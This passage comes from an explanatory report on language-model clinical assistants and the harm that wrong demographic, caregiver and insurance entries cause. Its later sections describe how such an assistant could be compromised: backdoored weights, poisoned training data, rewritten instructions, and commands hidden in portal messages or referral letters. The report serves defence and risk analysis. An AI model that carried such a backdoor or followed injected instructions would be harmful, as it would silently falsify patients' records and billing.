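# Language models in medical software: how a compromised clinical assistant could distort demographic and insurance records

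## Clinical assistants and the records they read and write

A clinical assistant is software built on a language model that reads or writes patient information for clinicians, office staff, patients or caregivers. The best-known kind turns a recording of a doctor's appointment into a written note. Others summarise charts, draft replies to patients, suggest billing codes or fill in insurers' forms. These assistants work inside or alongside the electronic health record (EHR), the system where a hospital or clinic keeps patient records. Besides diagnoses and test results, the record holds the patient's identity, the names of the people who look after them and the details of whoever pays. How far a tampered assistant could distort those entries depends on which of them it can reach, and this varies greatly between products.

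American hospitals have quickly adopted generative AI, meaning software that produces new text or other content. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. About 77% used generative AI, against 32% in a study of the year before. The 2024 figure appears to cover only tools integrated with the electronic health record, so it is probably fairer to compare it with the 61% of hospitals that had integrated tools in 2025, which is still nearly double.

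### From language model to product

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it to predict each next fragment in an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, when its predictions are wrong. They then train it further on sample answers and ratings so that it usually continues a question with a helpful reply. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. The model has no live access to a hospital's charts, and it keeps nothing between sessions unless other software puts the information back into its input.

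Very few hospitals train the models or build the assistants themselves. A large company trains a foundation model, a general model on which others build their products, and sells access to it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists chart summaries, care-team coordination and discharge work among the things developers build on its models. The developer adds instructions that come before whatever the user types and set the assistant's role and limits. Many products also retrieve documents, such as last month's letter from a specialist or an insurer's policy, and paste them into the model's input. Some products also have tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model's output contains a request in the right format. When a model "books an appointment", it only produces a line of structured text, which ordinary code reads to make the booking.

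Several organisations can therefore contribute to one product. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from a third-party developer and 61% had tools from the company that supplies their EHR, and many had both. Some 29% reported developing their own tools, though Richwine and colleagues suspect that most of these are commercial models with adjustments, such as rewritten instructions.

### The kinds of assistant in use

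The ambient scribe is the most common kind of clinical assistant, and 73% of the surveyed hospitals had one. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe how it works in an Amsterdam heart clinic. The doctor opens the patient's chart, asks for consent and taps a phone, which serves only as a microphone. When the visit ends, the phone uploads the recording, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and a language model drafts a structured note. The draft, sometimes with suggested orders, appears in the record 15 to 60 seconds later for the doctor to correct and sign. Because this scribe can read the chart, it can match a spoken "diuretic" to the furosemide 20 mg on the patient's medication list, which a stand-alone recorder could not do.

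Individual doctors report less use than hospitals do. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, fielded in January and February 2026, 72% of physicians had brought at least one AI application into their practice. The headline figure of 81% also counts awareness. Only 28% used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes. The two surveys are broadly compatible, since a hospital can count as an adopter when one department has a scribe, and the physician survey includes solo practices. British uptake was lower still, at least in 2025. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 general practitioners used a scribe that August.

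A chart summariser condenses a long record before a shift change, a transfer or an appointment. A third of the surveyed hospitals used one for nursing handoffs, and 26% used one for patients arriving from another setting. Epic supplies the EHR at 53% of the surveyed hospitals. Its summaries were in use at more than 300 organisations by August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

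Question-answering tools draw on medical literature, the patient's chart or both. *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026) describes one that covers more than 35 specialties. General chatbots now do similar work. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare can retrieve notes, laboratory results and medications from an Epic record but does not write to it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*.

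Message drafters propose replies to patients' messages in the hospital's online portal, and a clinician edits and sends the replies. About 42% of hospitals used AI to generate portal messages, and 19% of physicians used it to draft replies. Patient-facing chatbots, which 32% of hospitals had, answer patients directly.

Agents string together several tool calls to finish a task, such as placing an order or completing a form. The survey figures are least helpful here. About 45% of hospitals had AI that generates or suggests billing codes and 30% had AI that generates prior authorisations (requests for an insurer's approval before treatment), but neither figure measures how much of the work runs without a person. Registration is not among the 16 uses that Richwine and colleagues tabulated, though products for it exist. *Artera Launches Agentic Patient Intake and Real-Time Intake Hub* (Pennic,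 2026) describes agents that question patients by text, voice or web page and write the answers into the EHR. Oracle, another large EHR supplier, describes its own registration and insurance-eligibility agents as planned.

### The entries and who makes them

The relevant entries are in the demographic record (who the patient is), the caregiver record (who is responsible for them) and the insurance record (who pays). Practice varies, but clinics in the United States usually divide the work roughly as follows.

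| Entry | Who normally enters it |
|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, sex | Registration clerk, from an identity document or the patient's word; for a newborn, staff at the birth hospital |
| Race and ethnicity | Patient or parent on a form, or a clerk who asks |
| Preferred language, need for an interpreter | Patient or parent on a form, or a clerk; a nurse may correct it |
| Address and telephone number | Clerk, or the patient through the portal |
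| Parent or guardian | Clerk, from the accompanying adult; records staff add any custody papers |
| Emergency contact | Clerk, or the patient or parent on a form |
| Proxy (an adult with authority to act for the patient or see their portal account) | Records or portal staff, after checking the relationship |
| Insurer, member number, policyholder, policyholder's relationship to the patient | Clerk, mostly copied from the insurance card |
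| Dates of cover | Clerk, or software that queries the insurer |
| Authorisation numbers | Clerk or nurse who deals with the insurer |
| Diagnosis and procedure codes on the claim | Clinician, or a professional coder working from the signed note |

Apart from the codes, clinicians enter very little of a patient's demographic and insurance data. This matters when a product relies mainly on a clinician's signature as a safeguard, because the clinician may never have known the correct member number or guardian.

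### One child's visit, from registration to claim

Owen Pratt, an invented patient, is six and has asthma. His mother, Carla Mendes, insures him through her employer and reads more easily in Portuguese than in English. His father, Martin Pratt, lives at another address and is the emergency contact.

Two days before Owen's appointment, Carla gets a text message from the clinic's intake agent. The agent looks up Owen's record by name and date of birth, asks her to confirm his address and preferred language, and takes a photograph of her insurance card. Software then checks with the insurer that the policy covers Owen on the appointment date. An assistant at this stage reads the demographic, caregiver and insurance records. With write access, it could change almost any entry in the table above except the codes.

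On the morning of a visit, a summariser reads the chart and tells the paediatrician that Owen is a six-year-old boy with asthma who lives with his mother and has had two urgent visits since spring. The summariser does not change the record, but the paediatrician may rely on its summary and never open the registration page. During the visit, a scribe records the conversation, reads the chart and drafts the note. It could also write an order for a new inhaler and include a sentence in the note about who collects Owen from school. That sentence can contradict the caregiver record without altering it.

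The insurer requires advance approval for the inhaler. An assistant reads the note and the insurance record and fills in the request with Owen's name and date of birth, Carla's name as policyholder, the member number and the diagnosis. The completed request goes outside the clinic to the insurer. A coding assistant then reads the signed note and suggests a diagnosis code for mild persistent asthma and a procedure code for a routine office visit. A coder or the doctor confirms the codes, or the software files them automatically.

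Billing software assembles the claim without a language model, using existing fields that list Owen as the patient, Carla as the policyholder and "child" as the relationship, along with the member number, the authorisation number and the codes. An agent may check the claim before it goes out, or rewrite it if the insurer refuses it. After paying, the insurer typically sends its account of the payment to Carla, since she holds the policy. If she has a question, she writes through the portal, where a drafter reads the chart and composes a reply. The reply goes to whichever adult the clinic has set up as Owen's proxy.

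### FHIR and the tools an agent holds

Most of these exchanges between an assistant and a record need a common format, usually FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from Health Level Seven International. FHIR breaks a record into units called resources, each with a fixed set of fields. Owen's name, birth date, address and contacts go in a Patient resource. Carla can have her own RelatedPerson resource. The policy goes in a Coverage resource, with fields for the subscriber, the person covered, the relationship between them, the member number and the coverage dates. A program sends the EHR a GET request to read a resource, a POST request to create one, and a PUT or PATCH request to change an existing one. The EHR can allow or refuse each kind of request for each kind of resource.

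Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, give a concrete picture of what an agent receives. They built a test of 100 physician tasks, adapted from real consultations, on a FHIR server loaded with disguised patient records, and equipped each model with 14 tools:

- Nine tools search the record. They cover patient demographics, the problem list, laboratory results, vital signs, social history, medication orders, procedures, clinical notes and existing requests for tests or referrals.
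- Four tools create something: a medication order, a request for a test or referral, an appointment, or a message.
- One tool writes a file, such as a care plan, to the agent's workspace.

No tool on the list edits a Patient resource, and none touches Coverage. An agent with these tools could read Owen's birth date but not change it. However, all four creation tools require the agent to specify the patient, and the message tool has a recipient field. The agent could therefore still place an order in another child's chart or send a message to the wrong parent, while every demographic entry stays correct.

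PhysicianBench is a research environment for doctors' work, so its list doesn't show what a registration product can do. In a live system, the hospital sets the limits. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes a connection in which each user signs in individually and gets read access to approved FHIR resources, subject to confirmation by the hospital's Epic administrator. Those limits may change soon. Deans (2026) reports in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that Epic intends to let outside agents connect to its software that year through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI applications to data and tools. The Epic executive who announced the plan did not specify which clinical and administrative functions it would open. FHIR permissions also may not block all access. Brendan Keeler, an interoperability specialist at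 the consultancy HTD Health, said in the same discussion that software that operates the screens as a person would can sometimes reach parts of a workflow that the official connections do not expose.

### Three levels of access

Two assistants can read the same chart and carry very different risks, depending on what happens to their output. At the lowest level, an assistant drafts for approval. It has no write access, and its draft enters the official record only when a person adopts it, as the Amsterdam cardiologists do when they correct and sign a note. At the next level, it writes with approval, completing an order or form that a staff member sends with one click. An assistant that writes alone changes the record or submits the form itself, and people review the result only afterwards, if at all.

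Drafting and writing with approval differ less than they seem to, since both depend on how closely somebody reads the output. *Real results right now* (Epic, 2026) reports that staff at Summit Health accepted 92% of the responses Epic's billing assistant gave to prior-authorisation questions without edits. Epic presents this as a success, and it may well be one, but careless approval could also produce the same figure.

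Epic also expects that assistant to eventually complete coding sessions and submit appeals on its own, within limits that each organisation sets. Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026* names emergency and radiology visits as the starting point for autonomous coding. In *AI Scribes in Health Care*, Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025) describe a similar progression that earlier researchers had outlined for medical notes, from documentation led by people, to shared work, to systems that ask for human input only in exceptional cases. Leung and colleagues judged that health care was then moving into the shared stage.

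Some products for office work already go further. According to Pennic, Artera's intake agents write structured fields directly into the EHR and flag incomplete or mismatched records for staff. Those checks might not catch a wrong entry that is complete and matches the rest of the record. Athelas, which sells billing software, says its system posts payments on its own, from the bank deposit to the insurer's line-by-line account of what it paid. According to LA Times Studios' *Athelas Claims a First in Agentic Practice Management*, no peer-reviewed study has yet measured how agent-run billing software affects the accuracy of claims.

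## What a wrong demographic, caregiver or insurance entry does

A wrong birth date distorts a dose calculation in the same way whether a clerk mistyped it or a compromised assistant filled it in. Most of the evidence on harm therefore comes from ordinary mistakes, which hospitals have counted for years. A false entry can hurt patients in three ways. Staff and conventional software may act on it, for example by billing the wrong insurer. A language model may read it and give different advice. Researchers and developers may also build it into their statistics and models.

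### Age, sex and weight

Some entries go straight into arithmetic. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), roughly how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories usually calculate it from the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The standard formula appears in NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, a reference page from the United States' national kidney institute. For creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL it comes down to:

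eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ k)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

Here k is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and the result for women is also multiplied by 1.012. A 50-year-old with a creatinine of 1.2 gets a result of about 74 if recorded as a man and 55 if recorded as a woman. Doctors generally diagnose chronic kidney disease when the result stays below 60 for three months. Recording a man as a woman could therefore lead a doctor to diagnose him with a disease he doesn't have, or a pharmacist to cut his dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. The opposite mistake could hide a woman's kidney disease. Age matters less in this formula, since recording the same man's age as 70 instead of 50 lowers his result only to 65.

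Children's doses usually depend on weight. Weight is a measurement, not a demographic entry, but it feeds calculations in the same way. Owen Pratt, the invented six-year-old with asthma, might weigh 20 kg, or 44 pounds. If someone enters 44 in the kilogram field, every weight-based dose more than doubles. Grissinger, writing for the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, reviewed 1,291 reports of weight errors from 2008 to 2015. About 23% involved confusion between pounds and kilograms, and 75% of all the errors reached the patient. Those are shares of reported errors, so they don't show how often weights are wrong.

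### Names and birth dates

Hospitals use names and birth dates to help decide which record a piece of information belongs in. They often leave this to matching software, much of which uses the Fellegi-Sunter method, published in 1969. For each field, the method uses the probability m that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and the probability u that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement adds log₂(m/u) to a score, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is negative. The software links the two records if the total passes a threshold.

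Suppose birth dates agree in 95% of record pairs that belong to the same patient and in one of every 10,000 pairs that don't. Agreement then adds about 13 points to the match score and disagreement subtracts about 4, so altering one birth date lowers the correct match's score by more than 17 points. Strong agreement on name, address and telephone number might still be enough to link the records, but a record with few other details probably wouldn't be linked.

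Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, tested a version of the method on four Indiana databases, comparing its decisions with those of human reviewers on 62,000 pairs of records. Depending on the database and the patients' age group, the software found between 70% and 97% of the true matches. At least 88% of the links it made were right. Accuracy was lower where demographic data were missing or contradictory. In the statewide exchange, 62% of records had no race and 84% had no ethnicity. The software also used address and telephone number, so a wrong address can weaken a match as well as send mail to the wrong place.

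When a clerk or the software misses a match, one patient ends up with two records, each lacking information that is in the other. Barboi and colleagues estimate that 5% to 10% of hospital records are duplicates of this kind. A study at 12 American hospitals, which BMJ Group summarised in February 2026, compared 1,698 inpatients who had duplicate records with 4,388 similar inpatients who did not. About 11% of those with duplicates died in hospital, compared with 2.5% of the others, and 46% needed intensive care, compared with 19%.

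Missing allergies and histories may explain part of this, as the researchers suggest, but a good deal of it is probably because patients with duplicate records were sicker to begin with. The researchers could not account for each patient's number of diagnoses or previous visits. *Epidemiology of Patient Record Duplication*, a study of 3 million patients at one academic medical centre, found that people with more illnesses and visits were more likely to have duplicates. It also found that the odds of a duplicate were 35% higher for Black than for White patients, and 48% higher for Hispanic than for non-Hispanic patients.

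The opposite error, an overlay, puts two people's information in one record. It may well be worse, since a doctor can notice a gap more easily than a plausible history that belongs to somebody else. Proffitt writes in *Overlays* that the usual cause is a clerk who opens the wrong patient's record at registration, changes the core details and adds a new visit. An intake agent with write access could do the same. Proffitt's consultancy, Just Associates, cleans up patient indexes, and up to 1.3% of the possible duplicates it analysed between 2012 and 2016 were potential overlays.

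The worst outcomes come from treating one patient based on another's chart. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a man who lost a healthy kidney because he shared a name with a patient due for surgery. ECRI (2016), a patient-safety organisation, collected 7,613 wrong-patient reports from 181 organisations. In one, a team did not resuscitate a patient in cardiac arrest because it was following another patient's do-not-resuscitate order. About 13% of the errors arose at registration. Among the mix-ups that had a harm score, staff caught 91% before any harm occurred. The true share may be lower, because reporting is voluntary and organisations may be more likely to notice or share the errors they caught.

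### Address, language and proxy

Contact details determine who receives a test result. *New Patient Mistakenly Checked in as Another* (Green and Adelman, 2016) describes a 55-year-old man who went to a new doctor for a cholesterol test. The receptionist checked him in under the record of another patient with the same name and age. The doctor then sent the slightly raised result, with advice to diet for three months, to the other man's portal account. The other man already took cholesterol medication and hadn't had a blood test lately, so he rang the office. If the result hadn't looked wrong to him, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

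If the assistant replaced Owen's mother's address with his father's, the clinic would send appointment letters to a parent who may not be the one bringing him. If it changed Carla's preferred language from Portuguese to English, the clinic might not book an interpreter, and she could misunderstand how often to use the inhaler.

A false proxy entry is more serious. A proxy on Owen's portal account can read his notes and may learn where he lives and when his next appointment is. If a court has ordered the proxy to stay away, the entry could put Owen and his mother in danger. A false guardian entry can also delay treatment while the clinic looks for someone with the authority to consent. The counts above don't measure how often these errors happen, and a family may never find out that a letter went elsewhere.

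### Insurer, policyholder and dates of cover

Insurance errors are easier to count because insurers give a reason when they deny a claim. The largest set of figures comes from Optum (2024), which sells billing software and services to hospitals. It analysed about 124 million payment notices from more than 1,400 American hospitals in 2023. Insurers denied about 12% of claims, and registration or eligibility problems accounted for 24% of the denials, or about 3% of all claims.

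Wrong entries cause only some of the registration and eligibility denials. Half of these denials concerned coordination of benefits, meaning which of a patient's insurers should pay first. Another 27% came from patients who had reached a benefit limit. An out-of-date insurer on file can cause a coordination problem, but so can a patient who never told anyone about a second policy.

Optum's figure is a better guide than the much higher one in circulation, repeated by Barboi and colleagues, which attributes about a third of all denied claims to patient identification errors. Optum sells products to prevent denials, so it has a reason to make the problem look large, but it counted claims. The higher figure appears to come from a Black Book Research survey in which 1,392 health technology managers gave their own estimates, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Duplicate patient records cost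 hospitals almost 2k per inpatient stay*. Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s to blame for claim denials?* reports that 32% of 250 billing and finance staff named bad registration data among the top reasons for denials, but that is a share of staff, not of denied claims.

Insurers' reports suggest paperwork problems on a similar scale, though they don't separate out registration problems. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) found that insurers on the federal marketplace denied 19% of in-network claims, and that 25% of the reasons they gave were administrative. The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission's *Evidence of Administrative Complexity* (2026) reports that insurers there denied 20.4% of 45.9 million claims in 2024. They denied 16.6% of all claims for administrative reasons such as late filing or missing documents, and 2.7% because the plan did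 not cover the member, the provider or the service.

Neither dataset shows how many patients ended up paying. An insurer may deny a claim because a misspelled name matches no member, then pay it once the clinic corrects the spelling. The Massachusetts figures count that as one denied claim and one paid claim. KFF's denial rate excludes claims that insurers paid on resubmission, but its count of denial reasons still includes the first denial. KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims and that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials.

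For Owen, a wrong policyholder or end date would probably mean a refused claim, a bill to Carla and several phone calls. An error in the advance approval for his inhaler could do more damage, because he would have to wait for the drug or his mother would have to pay for it. And if the clinic bills the wrong insurer, it may not discover the mistake until the right insurer's filing deadline has passed.

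### Diagnosis codes and stolen identities

A false diagnosis code changes who gets paid and how much. Medicare, for example, pays the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans more for members whose diagnoses predict higher costs, so a false code for heart failure brings the insurer extra money for a disease the patient doesn't have. The patient may not see any difference on a bill, but the code can stay in their medical history, and the next doctor may avoid a suitable drug because of it.

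Medical identity theft has similar effects. A thief who gets treatment under someone else's name and member number can leave a diagnosis or an allergy in the victim's record, and may use up benefits the victim needs later. A compromised assistant could mix patients' records in the same way, without an impostor, by writing one patient's diagnoses into another's chart.

### When a language model reads the false entry

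Age and sex should influence medical advice. If a wrong birth year in Owen's record makes him sixteen, an assistant that suggests a teenager's dose is working properly but is still dangerous. Income, housing and race should seldom change emergency treatment, so researchers test for bias by changing only those labels and comparing the answers.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) summarises a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The researchers took 1,000 emergency department cases and gave each one 32 different patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details the same. Nine language models then made more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage priority, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income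 patients.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models sent patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended a mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients roughly six to seven times as often as for other groups. All nine models showed these patterns. More care isn't necessarily better, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks.

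In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, from the same group, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. They also inserted one invented medical detail into each case. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invention in 65% of runs, against 53% for GPT-4o. This may be the more relevant result for a tampered record, because a false diagnosis in a chart is the same kind of detail. Adding a single instruction cut the rate to under 8%, so the weakness may be fairly easy to reduce, at least when the assistant's developers know to add it.

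A newer paper, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), found no such bias in the advice it tested. Young and Matthews gave acute-pain and other pain cases to 24 configurations of 17 models and varied the patient's race and sex, either stated directly or implied by a name. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The models differed far more from one another. Depending on the configuration, the same White male reference patients got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Young and Matthews are cautious about the opioid result because their smaller study could not rule out racial or sex differences of about 20 percentage points.

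These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Young and Matthews tested pain treatment and did not vary income or housing. They also describe an earlier triage audit that compared models' answers with patients' later outcomes. In that audit, homelessness and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance status did not. The evidence on insurance conflicts, because *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that three Chinese models did respond to insurance status, and one of them, Qwen, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often.

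There is fairly good evidence that a false housing or income entry would change a model's advice. The evidence for race is weaker, and the effect may depend on the model and the task. Both findings are less certain for real records because most of these tests stated the patient's background outright, whereas a real record might only contain the address of a shelter. Young and Matthews cite work showing that different cues for the same group can produce effects that differ in size and even direction.

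### Statistics and later models

Hospitals, health departments and researchers use the same records to compare groups of patients. How much errors distort a comparison depends on which group's patients are misrecorded. In a hypothetical hospital, 30% of the 1,000 Portuguese-speaking patients and 10% of the 9,000 English-speaking patients had an emergency asthma visit last year, a true gap of 20 percentage points.

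- If clerks list 200 Portuguese speakers, picked at random, as English speakers, the gap hardly moves. It falls to 19.6 points, because 200 people make little difference to a group of 9,000.
- If they list 200 English speakers as Portuguese speakers, the gap falls to 16.7 points.
- If someone relabels only 100 Portuguese speakers but picks those who had an emergency visit, the gap falls to about 11 points.

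Someone who could choose which entries to change would therefore need far fewer of them than carelessness would to hide a disparity.

Real records already have more gaps for some groups of patients than for others. *Investigating Primary Care Indications* compared one EHR with the Massachusetts death registry. Among 3,638 patients whom the registry listed as dead, the EHR had no death record for 42.9% of those without a primary care doctor and 25.6% of those with one. A researcher who relied on the EHR alone would miss a larger share of deaths among patients without a primary care doctor, and might conclude that going without one is safer than it is.

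Software that learns from records can pick up the same distortions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a care-management algorithm that used past spending to estimate medical need. Less had been spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The spending figures were genuine. False insurance entries or codes could skew a later model in much the same way, and its developers would be less likely to find out why, though neither of these studies tested that.

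### Which harms a correction repairs

A wrong entry stays uncorrected until someone notices it. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 surveyed patients (17.8%) had noticed errors in their records, including wrong personal details, diagnoses and medications. In another survey, *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, the share was 12.4%. Both figures depend on patients checking their records and knowing what the records should contain.

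Correcting a record can cause new problems. CRICO's *Issue 28 Patient Safety Alerts* describes a patient whom staff registered under the record of someone with the same name and a similar birth date. Staff then created a second registration under the right number, and the care team used both records until the second hospital day, when a laboratory result didn't fit the patient's history. The hospital could not merge the records until discharge because merging would have cancelled all the patient's active orders. *Duplicate Medical Records in the Inpatient Setting, Perceptions and Experiences* reports similar problems at University of Colorado Hospital, where merging charts can lose orders and temporarily lock staff out.

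American privacy law lets patients ask for corrections, but a corrected entry mostly helps from that day on.

| False entry | What a correction usually repairs | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex or weight | Later calculations | Doses the patient has already had, and diagnoses that rest on the old result |
| Name or birth date | Where new results go | Another person's history in notes that staff have copied |
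| Address, language or proxy | Who gets the next message | Anything the wrong person has read, and appointments the patient missed |
| Insurer, policyholder or dates of cover | Claims that the clinic can still resubmit | Claims past the deadline, and treatment the patient gave up |
| Diagnosis code | The hospital's own list of diagnoses | Copies at insurers and other hospitals |

A hospital can't always recover the money it loses to a wrong entry. Optum classed half of the avoidable registration and eligibility denials as impossible to recover. Copies of the entry are even harder to correct, because a hospital that fixes its own chart may not know which insurers, specialists and researchers received the old version. If a developer has already trained a model on that version, correcting the chart doesn't change the model, and the developer would have to retrain it on the corrected data.

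## What counts as a compromised assistant

Suppose an AI intake agent lists a child's father as the insurance policyholder, although the policy belongs to the child's mother. The agent may have misread a blurred photograph of the insurance card, or somebody may have tampered with the agent. A clerk can fix a single misreading in a minute, but a tampered agent will keep writing false entries for other children.

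A compromised assistant is one whose behaviour someone has deliberately altered to serve a party other than the patient and the institution using it, without their knowledge. Four questions help to apply this definition:

1. Did someone make the change on purpose?
2. Is the institution unaware of it?
3. Does the behaviour appear only under certain conditions, for example with one insurer's members?
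4. Where does the change sit: in the model's weights, its instructions, the documents it retrieves or the software connected to it?

Whether an assistant is compromised depends only on intent and concealment. The conditions under which it misbehaves affect how hard the tampering is to find. An agent that swapped every policyholder would soon cause a wave of refused claims, but one that did it to ten families a year might go unnoticed. The location of the tampering affects who can repair it. A vendor can read an assistant's instructions, which are ordinary text, and a programmer can review the connected software. Nobody can check billions of weights by reading them, so a hospital would depend on the supplier to retrain or replace the model. A planted document stays in the chart even if the hospital replaces the assistant, so the next one will read it too.

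### Errors, bias, updates and misuse

Owen's record could end up with the wrong policyholder in at least five ways.

| Cause | On purpose? | Institution unaware? | Only under certain conditions? | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error: the agent misreads a blurred card | No | Until someone notices | No fixed pattern | Usually the weights |
| Learned bias: the agent favours fathers because most policyholders in its training data were fathers | No | Often | Yes, it follows the type of family | Weights |
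| Drift: a model update changes how the agent reads the "subscriber" line | The update was, the effect wasn't | Often | Sometimes | Weights or instructions |
| Open misuse: a clerk tells the agent to enter Martin | Yes | Perhaps, but the clerk knows | Only when the clerk asks | The clerk's request |
| Compromise: someone has set the agent to enter the wrong parent | Yes | Yes | Often | Any of the four places |

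A clinic can't tell from one wrong entry whether its assistant has been compromised, and even a pattern of entries may mislead it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiology system that someone has trained to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Doctors don't raise an alarm at first because the errors look like the health disparities they already know about.

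The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) draws a similar line between tampering and misuse in its guide to attacks on AI. It defines an integrity violation as interference that makes a system work against its intended objectives and towards the attacker's, and misuse as getting around the limits set by the system's owner. The first definition works well when the attacker is an outsider, but less well when the company that sets the objectives is serving someone else's interests, because the software is then doing what its maker intended. The definition used here therefore refers to the patient and the institution.

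### Who could do it

A model supplier or one of its employees could alter the weights directly. Outsiders can also influence the weights through the training data, which developers often collect from the web. NIST describes how an attacker could buy lapsed web addresses that a published dataset still lists and put new content there. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, and it can survive further training by the companies that build on the model. A vendor may therefore sell a tampered assistant without knowing it. In Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, a single tampered foundation model affects 50 to 200 institutions.

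A software vendor controls the model's instructions and the connected software, so it can change much of what is recorded without altering the model. It could tell a scribe to prefer certain diagnoses, or write ordinary code that changes a member number after the model has produced the right one.

Abtahi and colleagues concentrate on hospital insiders such as documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators, whose normal jobs let them add to the data a model learns from. These people could compromise the model through that data without seeing its code. An insider who manages the assistant's settings could rewrite its instructions directly.

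To compromise an assistant, an outsider may only need to get text into a record, perhaps through a portal message or a referral letter. Language models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text, so a model may follow a command hidden in a document. Abtahi and colleagues also imagine a group that books real appointments and recites scripted histories, which a scribe would then record as genuine. They estimate that this would cost $50,000 to $200,000, but they have low confidence in the scenario and know of no precedent.

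### Practice Fusion and the record of incidents

The clearest precedent involves a vendor but no language model. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors its electronic health record software, generally for free, and earned money partly by selling drug companies alerts that appeared on doctors' screens. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

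The fullest account of the Practice Fusion case is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true. Practice Fusion and an opioid maker first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but they dropped that idea and developed an alert to raise the opioid maker's sales. Practice Fusion's March 2015 pitch listed as targets patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than the opioid maker's extended-release products and earned it less. Practice Fusion's staff calculated that the opioid maker would get back 5.8 to 7.8 times what it paid.

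The contract took effect in March 2016 and was worth $959,700. It stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the client's products. But the client's marketing staff helped with the design, and at their request the draft included extended-release opioids among the treatments.

The alert went live on 6 July 2016 and had three parts:

- A prompt to record a pain score.
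- A prompt to question patients in more detail if they had a chronic pain diagnosis or had scored four or more out of ten at least twice in three months.
- A prompt to choose a follow-up plan from a menu, which listed opioids, including extended-release ones, on an equal footing with physical therapy and ordinary painkillers.

The menu did not account for the severity of the pain. Federal guidelines reserved extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. Staff at both companies had read the guidelines while developing the alert.

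The alert ran until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Health care providers who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. That comparison alone can't show how many prescriptions the alert caused, because doctors who treat more patients in pain probably saw more alerts.

The client was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. According to the Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*, the company pleaded guilty in November 2020, and its chairman admitted that one purpose of the prompt was to increase sales. Practice Fusion has admitted only to the opioid deal. Its civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and claims that it had obtained certification for its software by deception, but those remain allegations.

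The alert meets both parts of the definition. Practice Fusion designed it to benefit a drug company, and it looked like ordinary clinical advice. When a Purdue lawyer questioned the programme in December 2016, the lawyer received review materials that did not explain its commercial aim. The alert ran on fixed rules in connected software, which a programmer could have read. It steered prescriptions but did not rewrite patients' identity or insurance records, so it shows that a vendor can have the motive and opportunity for concealment, but is little evidence of whether a language model would make such a scheme easier.

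Nobody appears to have publicly documented a backdoored clinical assistant altering real patients' records. Abtahi and colleagues, who drew on 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025, describe their eight attack scenarios as projections. The absence of known cases is somewhat reassuring, but such tampering would be easy to mistake for something else, and assistants that write to records on their own are new. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from analysis rather than real cases, that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoned training data.

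### A scribe that raises billing

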